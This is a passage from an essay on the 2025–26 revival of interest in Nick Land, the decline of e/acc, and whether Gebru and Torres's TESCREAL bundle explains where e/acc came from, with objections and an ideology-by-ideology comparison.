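Interest in Land revived in 2025. Spike Art Magazine's *Nick Land November* describes the surprise of seeing the television host Tucker Carlson hold up the Numogram, the CCRU's occult number diagram. Carlson's guest was Conrad Flynn, a researcher of the occult. According to The New World, Flynn called Land "huge in Silicon Valley" and said that engineers were building the demons of the Book of Revelation. The Financial Times and the magazine Compact also ran long articles on Land, and Tablet called him the most important name in Silicon Valley "you've never heard of".

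Spike's columnist gives two reasons for the revival of interest in Land. One is political, since Vice-President JD Vance was in the audience for the blogs where Land's later ideas circulated. The other is that Land's picture of capital escaping human control had begun to look accurate, though the columnist blames companies and weak regulation rather than fate. Either reason could have made Land famous in 2025 even if nobody in e/acc had read him.

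In February 2026, the month the New Yorker published its profile, admirers held a party for Land at a San Francisco mansion. A reporter for VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* heard that the mansion belonged to David Holz, founder of the AI image company Midjourney. Wolf Tivy, who founded the magazine Palladium, hosted the party. Land met Yarvin for the first time there, and later talked with Grimes by a fire pit while guests asked questions.

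Land spoke about Calvinism, the simulation hypothesis and cosmic despair. He said he still thought Yarvin's model of government was unsurpassed and would love to see the world "shattered into a patchwork of microstates". VICE's account mentions neither e/acc nor its founders. Grimes is a link of a kind between Land's talk and e/acc, since she had warned the founders in March 2023 that they were "freaking people out", but she was a celebrity guest on both occasions.

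The party shows that Land has admirers with money and connections in the AI industry. They seem to have come for his neoreactionary politics and mysticism at least as much as for his theory of capital. One guest, the podcaster Justin Murphy, was closer in mood to Andreessen than to Land. He was puzzled by how gloomy Land and Yarvin sounded, and told the reporter, "We've got AI! We've got crypto! We've got power!"

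Scholarly interest in Land began well before e/acc and the magazine profiles. Lê wrote most of his book about Land in 2017 and 2018, according to The Paris End's (2026) report on the book's Melbourne launch.

### What remained by 2026

Verdon still argues from physics. On 25 March 2026, a16z crypto, an arm of Andreessen's firm, released his debate with Buterin as *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). Its chapter list gives more than 21 minutes to thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation before the "core disagreement", and no chapter title mentions Land. According to a summary on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Buterin warned that AI could concentrate power and wanted decentralised defences against it, while Verdon thought broad acceleration was the best protection against monopoly. Andreessen, Verdon's most powerful backer, still justifies speed differently. On 1 January, his firm re-released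 Horowitz and Andreessen's (2023) discussion of the manifesto, again as an answer to pessimism about technology.

By then, some commentators were calling e/acc almost dead, with few mentions of it on Twitter or popular technology podcasts. One explanation is that e/acc had succeeded, since putting "e/acc" in a profile no longer set believers in AI apart once nearly everyone agreed that AI mattered. Others thought the movement had really wanted an unregulated technology industry, and that its supporters lost interest as they got closer to having one. Another explanation is that people were disappointed, because they came to associate AI with insecure jobs and mediocre products instead of a grand future.

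*What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* (Maréchal, 2026) gives some support to the first explanation. Maréchal complained in September that mainstream discussion treats AI's power to transform everything as settled fact, while people avoid the stranger beliefs behind that conclusion. To show how far those beliefs have spread, she cites SpaceX, which relied heavily on the promise of AGI when it sold shares to the public in June.

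But many of e/acc's opponents fear AI because they also expect it to transform everything, so the movement cannot take all the credit. The parts of e/acc that became common are mostly those it shared with Andreessen: faith in growth, hostility to regulation and the belief that delay causes deaths. Investors can hold all three views without having heard of dissipative adaptation or wanting machines to succeed humanity.

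## Does TESCREAL explain where e/acc came from?

TESCREAL explains fairly well why e/acc and its opponents imagine such similar futures. It is less useful for tracing where e/acc's founders got their ideas, but Gebru and Torres designed it to explain why companies were trying to build AGI at all, rather than to trace those sources. Torres applied their answer to e/acc in December 2023, four months before First Monday published the paper.

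### Why seven ideologies make one bundle

As Jaiswal explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), a summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres used three kinds of material: writings by leading figures in the effort to build AGI, investigative reporting on projects and their funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They gave four reasons for treating the seven ideologies as one bundle:

1. The ideologies share a history and many members. All of them are closely connected to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed, and the same people keep turning up in several of them.
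2. They share an eschatology, meaning a belief about humanity's ultimate fate. Technology will bring either paradise or extinction, and some of the people who warn of extinction still think the prize is worth the risk.
3. Many members hold discriminatory attitudes and attach great importance to IQ.
4. They have rich and powerful supporters, who have put tens of billions of dollars into them.

The claim about membership is the best supported. Yudkowsky went from the Extropian mailing list to a singularitarian institute and LessWrong, and Bostrom, who was on the same list, later wrote some of the papers that longtermists rely on. Effective altruism fits less well, since its early members favored malaria nets for their low cost, a reason that doesn't depend on transhumanism.

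In a June 2023 essay for Truthdig, Torres compared the ideologies to suburban sprawl, in which towns grow into one another until their borders are hard to find. The acronym's letters are supposed to follow roughly the order in which the ideologies appeared. That order fits cosmism poorly, since Goertzel's manifesto came out in 2010, after LessWrong and the first effective-altruist groups.

The funding is better evidence of the TESCREAL ideologies' influence than of their unity. The paper lists billionaires including Moskovitz, who funds research on AI risk, and Andreessen, who thinks such research does harm. It also lists Buterin, who proposed d/acc because he was unhappy with both sides.

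### The claim about eugenics

Gebru and Torres divide modern eugenics into two waves. Francis Galton started the first in the years after Darwin published his theory, and it declined in the 1970s. Its supporters wanted people with desirable traits to have more children ("positive" eugenics) and tried to stop people they judged unfit from having any ("negative" eugenics). The second wave came in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. Its supporters say they have nothing to do with the prejudices of the first wave. Gebru and Torres doubt this and offer the TESCREAL ideologies as the second wave's prime example.

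Julian Huxley connects the two waves. According to Globaia, a website with a digest of the paper, he developed transhumanism while he was president of the British Eugenics Society, from 1959 to 1962. That can't be quite right, because his essay "Transhumanism" dates from 1957. But the earlier date does little to separate his transhumanism from eugenics, which he had been arguing for since before the Second World War.

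The link between Huxley and the Extropians is weaker. They shared the word "transhumanism" and a broad hope for humanity's future, but Huxley expected people to remain human, and More took his economics from Hayek. Torres, in a later reference-work entry, also traced the movement to nineteenth-century Russian cosmism. The cosmist Fedorov wanted to resurrect everyone who had ever died, fit or unfit, which is close to the opposite of choosing who should be born. Eugenics is therefore at most one of several sources of the movement.

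The evidence about attitudes is more direct. Bostrom wrote to the Extropian list in the 1990s that black people are less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023 and repudiated the email, but Torres complains that he never withdrew the claim about race and intelligence. Bostrom also listed as an existential risk that humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species", a worry Galton's followers shared. Torres also cites a former effective altruist's report in Vox that leaders had tested a scorecard that took points off members with an IQ below 120.

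These cases show that some influential people brought old ideas about heredity into the new movements. The paper calls such attitudes "pervasive", but a collection of quotations can't show how many people hold them.

None of the cases involves e/acc's founders, and Beff's argument does not depend on ranking people by race or IQ. Of the figures in e/acc's background, Land has the clearest interest in race science, and he is not in the acronym.

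### Torres's "family dispute"

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within a week, many journalists described the events as a battle between effective altruists and accelerationists. Torres thought they had exaggerated the difference between the two groups. Torres wrote in the December 2023 essay, also for Truthdig, that the two would be about an inch apart on a map of ideologies five feet square, and that both would be three feet from AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers.

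Torres grants two differences. Longtermists think AGI could kill everyone and e/acc's members do not. And longtermists want to maximise value, such as the total of pleasurable experience, while e/acc wants to maximise energy use. Torres considers both small beside what the two have in common:

- **Altruism.** Verdon calls e/acc "emergent altruism", because he expects free competition to spread benefits from the bottom up. In a 2023 interview he said that "EA and e/acc align on quite a few things".
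- **Size.** MacAskill argues that if future people live well enough, a civilisation "twice as large is twice as good". Verdon and his colleagues want interstellar transport and a growing population.
- **Stagnation.** Verdon calls it "far more dangerous than growth", and MacAskill fears it too.
- **Existential risk.** E/acc claims to reduce this risk as well, but for "life itself, as a whole" and not for humans in particular.
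- **Successors.** Beff accused transhumanists of loyalty to biology. Torres answers that most of them have none, and that longtermists would welcome a civilisation of digital people.
- **Markets.** Longtermists mostly favour them and make an exception for AGI. When somebody on Twitter asked for a version of e/acc that left out nuclear weapons, bioweapons and a few other dangers, Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's institute replied that the word for it was "doomer".

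Torres then identifies the other TESCREAL ideologies in e/acc, linking the technocapital singularity to singularitarianism and Verdon's "pinches of cosmism" to cosmism. Torres also reads Andreessen's remark that slowing AI is a form of murder as an application of the Extropians' proactionary principle. Torres calls e/acc "an updated version of Extropianism centered around AGI", but would not add it to the acronym, seeing both doomers and accelerationists as variants of the ideologies it already covers.

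The point about successors rests on a doubtful inference. Torres quotes Bostrom as counting it a catastrophe if machines without consciousness replaced biological life, and infers that Bostrom would accept replacement by conscious machines. But Bostrom called this only one type of catastrophe, so he could also consider replacement by conscious machines a catastrophe.

Distances on Torres's map also depend on which questions the mapmaker asks. Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that the three groups look like this:

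| | Wants to settle space | Welcomes machine minds | Fears AI could kill everyone | Wants AI regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E/acc | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Longtermism | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| AI ethics | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Across the first two columns, the straight-line distance between e/acc and longtermism is 1 point, and between longtermism and AI ethics it is about 11. Across all four columns, those distances are 12 and 13. Torres is right to group e/acc with longtermism on the far future, but a legislator deciding whether to license AI companies next year would group the movements differently.

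Another problem with using the essay as evidence of descent is that it treats e/acc as Verdon's "brainchild". One of the essay's best parallels between e/acc and longtermism is the admission that advancing technology makes it easier to extinguish conscious life. But swarthy wrote that admission, in a post whose opening he had copied from Land. Torres mentions Land in one sentence, writing that e/acc has "some connection" to him.

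### Objections and replies

Brennan, whose critique appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, accepts part of the thesis. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything to do with AI, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon get very strange, and that descendants of humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and equal laws. An outsider needs to know these assumptions to follow the quarrel, and the acronym can help.

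Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who joins it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Similarly, in the circles around e/acc, one LessWrong reader liked the proactionary principle but refused the e/acc label and did not want to be uploaded.

Torres answered this in a list of frequently asked questions about the term, denying ever claiming that everyone who identifies with one or more of the letters is a "TESCREAList" and noting that some effective altruists care about neither AGI nor longtermism. Gebru and Torres also write in the paper that the ideologies drive the race to AGI even though not everyone in the race subscribes to them.

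The reply would be more convincing if Torres had kept to one definition. In the June 2023 essay, Torres first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses "most or all" of the bundle, which would mean at least four of the seven ideologies, but later as "anyone who's linked to more than one". A doctor who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities and thinks future generations matter a great deal is linked to two, effective altruism and longtermism. She may never have thought about uploading her mind, but she is a TESCREAList by the second definition, though not by the first.

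Torres and Brennan also disagree about whether longtermism is dangerous. Torres argues that people who expect an astronomically good future could justify almost any sacrifice to reach it. Brennan answers that analytic moral philosophy, the style of ethics that longtermists practise, is full of repugnant thought experiments, and that Torres has found little evidence of longtermists acting on theirs. 80,000 Hours, for example, consistently advises against taking harmful jobs. Brennan thinks the real dispute is factual, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

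James Hughes, who chronicled the Extropians' politics, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, object to the TESCREAL label from the left. In their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they accuse critics of these philosophies of inventing a toxic bundle that a cabal of Silicon Valley elites supposedly promotes. They say the label lets people "thingify" a complicated set of philosophies, some of which contradict each other. They want a left-wing futurism that would correct the philosophies' faults and keep their hopes. They were still making this case in July 2025, on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

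Hughes has a stake in this as a left-wing transhumanist, but he also has evidence. In the 2002 poll he reported, 56% of the Extropian list called themselves libertarians or anarchists, so even the most libertarian of the seven currents had a large minority who did not. Still, "conspiracy theory" is the wrong name for the thesis, because Gebru and Torres describe people who openly shared mailing lists, donors and hopes, and their argument doesn't require a secret plan. A fairer criticism is that they overreach. Torres wrote in June 2023 that little about AI "makes sense outside the TESCREAL framework", though Torres concedes in the same essay that Microsoft and Google want to make money.

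Other objectors don't recognise themselves in the label. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had "never in my life met a cosmist" and was surprised to be told that he was great friends with them. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, a post defending the term, argues that people can reasonably dislike being called TESCREALists and still be TESCREALists. A commenter replied that one could say that about any slur. Andreessen, by contrast, put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while in 2023, next to "AI accelerationist". He was presumably teasing his critics, and the label was already in the news by then, so the profile is no evidence about e/acc's origins.

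In 2026 the philosopher Seth Lazar called the term "highly polemical" and said it leaves out parts of the history of AI that don't fit. Torres replied that polemic is "in the eye of the beholder", which doesn't address Lazar's second point. People wanted to build thinking machines before the Extropians existed, and Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965.

### Have scholars tested it?

Scholars have mostly adopted the thesis or avoided it. *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), a paper about anti-Blackness in AI safety, builds on the link Gebru and Torres draw between the TESCREAL bundle and eugenics. It argues that when the bundle's members promise to liberate humanity, their idea of humanity excludes black and other marginalised people. This argument concerns whom the movements serve and adds no new evidence about who influenced whom.

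*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, groups the ideologies differently. It describes a doctrine that technology drives social change and is better than every other way of solving problems. E/acc and transhumanism both express this doctrine, while longtermism is used both to justify building AGI and to warn against it. This account fits e/acc's quarrel with longtermists better than the TESCREAL bundle does, and it doesn't require the ideologies to share a lineage. Thomas (2025) likewise proposes adding an "up" and "down" axis to the usual left and right, and examines how "up" politics has influenced techno-utopian and authoritarian ideologies.

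Two earlier papers distinguish more carefully between these movements. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes the seven as "distinct but overlapping communities" whose ideas gave rise to research on aligning AI with human values. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) treats accelerationism as a view outside the bundle that overlaps with other ideas about the future but has its own facets, such as hyperstition. It presents e/acc as a counterpoint to effective altruism.

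Testing whether the TESCREAL views form a bundle would start with a survey. Suppose that among 1,000 AI researchers, 300 are transhumanists and 200 are longtermists. If the two views were unrelated, about 60 people would hold both. If 150 did, the views would clearly go together. No such survey of all seven groups seems to exist, and even a good one would show only whether the beliefs cluster today, not whether one came from another. The founders' own record is still better evidence of e/acc's origins.

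### The evidence, ideology by ideology

The table applies the four kinds of evidence to each letter of the acronym. Contact counts only if it came before e/acc launched. The last row gives Land's accelerationism for comparison.

| Ideology | What founders said | Distinctive wording | Early contact | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Beff set e/acc apart from it in 2022; in 2023 he recalled an earlier transhumanist "bent" | "Post-humanist", a common word | None known | Strong: minds may leave biology |
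| Extropianism | Nothing | "Extropic", the name of Verdon's company | None known | Strong: markets, space, optimism |
| Singularitarianism | Nothing | "Singularity", but by way of Land | None known | Partial: speed, but no self-improving machine |
| Cosmism | "Pinches of cosmism", date unknown | None | None known | Strong for the modern form, weak for the Russian |
| Rationalism | Named as an opponent | None | Beff had friends who read LessWrong | Partial: AI decides the future |
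| Effective altruism | Named as a target | "Effective", a parody | Shear's remark that they are "mostly the same people", without names | Partial: ranking actions by impact |
| Longtermism | Bayeslord had read Bostrom with alarm | None; "the light of consciousness" came from Musk | None known | Strong on space and digital minds, opposed on delay |
| Land's accelerationism | Named in a 2022 footnote | "Technocapital singularity" and 38 copied words | None known | Strong on the process, opposed on its purpose |

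The table shows that all seven TESCREAL ideologies resemble e/acc, but it has little other evidence connecting them to it. Transhumanism has the strongest case for being a source of e/acc, because Beff said he held transhumanist views before e/acc existed. Almost everything the founders said about rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism was hostile.

A movement can descend from one it attacks, as Protestantism did from the Catholic Church. But Luther had been a Catholic monk, and there is no comparable record of Beff, bayeslord or swarthy belonging to effective altruism or the Rationalist community before 2022.

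### What the bundle explains, and what it leaves out

The bundle explains the background to e/acc's quarrel. Beff and Bostrom both already took seriously a future in which machines might replace humanity and fill the galaxy, probably in part because of decades of transhumanist writing, so they could argue about its timing. Most people would find the idea absurd or horrible and would not ask how fast it should happen. The bundle also helps explain why a doomer like Shear can call himself "basically e/acc on literally everything except" human-level AI.

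TESCREAL leaves out the most distinctive parts of e/acc. Swarthy copied Land's theory of capital and Beff started from England's physics, and neither came from the seven ideologies in the acronym. TESCREAL also doesn't explain why e/acc appeared when it did. The founders said they were reacting to effective altruists, who had new money and political ambitions in early 2022. Because TESCREAL treats e/acc and effective altruism as variants of one movement, it explains little about why e/acc rebelled.

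The theory may also be so broad that it fits everything. Torres's bundle includes people who want to speed AI up, people who want to ban it and people who want a six-month pause. The best way to make the thesis testable is to say what would count against it. A fair candidate would be a movement that wanted fast AI but had no interest in space or successor minds. Tan's version of e/acc, with its talk of "human abundance", comes close. By that test, TESCREAL describes e/acc's founders better than some of the people who joined them later.

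### Does a shared history discredit the ideas?

Gebru and Torres's paper raises two questions that readers often confuse: whether the seven currents share a history, and whether that history, if it includes eugenics, counts against what their members believe now. Transhumanism and its close relatives largely do share a history, but effective altruism shares less of it. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, moves quickly to the second question. It says that because the framework behind much of the push for AGI comes out of eugenics, the same racism, ableism and sexism remain widespread in the movement to build it.

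*Against TESCREALISM* objects that anyone can discredit anything by putting it in an arbitrary set with some bad things. An opponent of moderate Muslims can group them with terrorists, and an opponent of atheism can point to the people atheist regimes killed. The comparison is a little unfair, because the seven ideologies share members and a mailing list, so they are not an arbitrary set. But these connections don't by themselves make one ideology guilty of another's wrongs.

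*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the method to the critics themselves. It traces their talk of millenarian cults to early and mid-twentieth-century disputes among theologians and political thinkers, which it says still influence people on the left without their noticing. An unexamined ancestry shouldn't be enough to discredit a view, and if it were, it might discredit the critics' view too.

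E/acc has a more direct link to first-wave eugenics than any in the TESCREAL acronym. Beff's notes cite the fundamental theorem of natural selection, by Ronald Fisher, a committed eugenicist. Fisher published it in a 1930 book, roughly the last third of which is about human heredity and the birth rates of different classes. But Beff's use of the theorem fails because firms don't meet its conditions, not because of Fisher's politics. Galton, also a eugenicist, gave statisticians correlation and regression, which researchers now use to measure racial bias in algorithms.

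The history behind a claim matters more when people accept the claim on trust than when they can check the reasoning. If a writer says that some groups are less intelligent and offers only his own judgement as evidence, it is relevant that he belongs to a tradition with a long record of getting this wrong. Gebru and Torres make an argument that readers can check. They say that engineers should build systems with a defined purpose, because a test has to specify a task and so nobody can design proper tests for a system meant to do everything. An engineer could accept or reject this argument without knowing anything about Huxley.

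An ancestry can also help critics find assumptions to question. Galton's followers tended to treat intelligence as a single quantity of which more is always better, and many people who work on AGI do the same. So does Beff, when he argues that higher intelligence will spread because it is better at finding resources. He may be right, but bacteria have little or no intelligence and are among the most successful living things, so he needs to say what kind of intelligence he means and where it helps.
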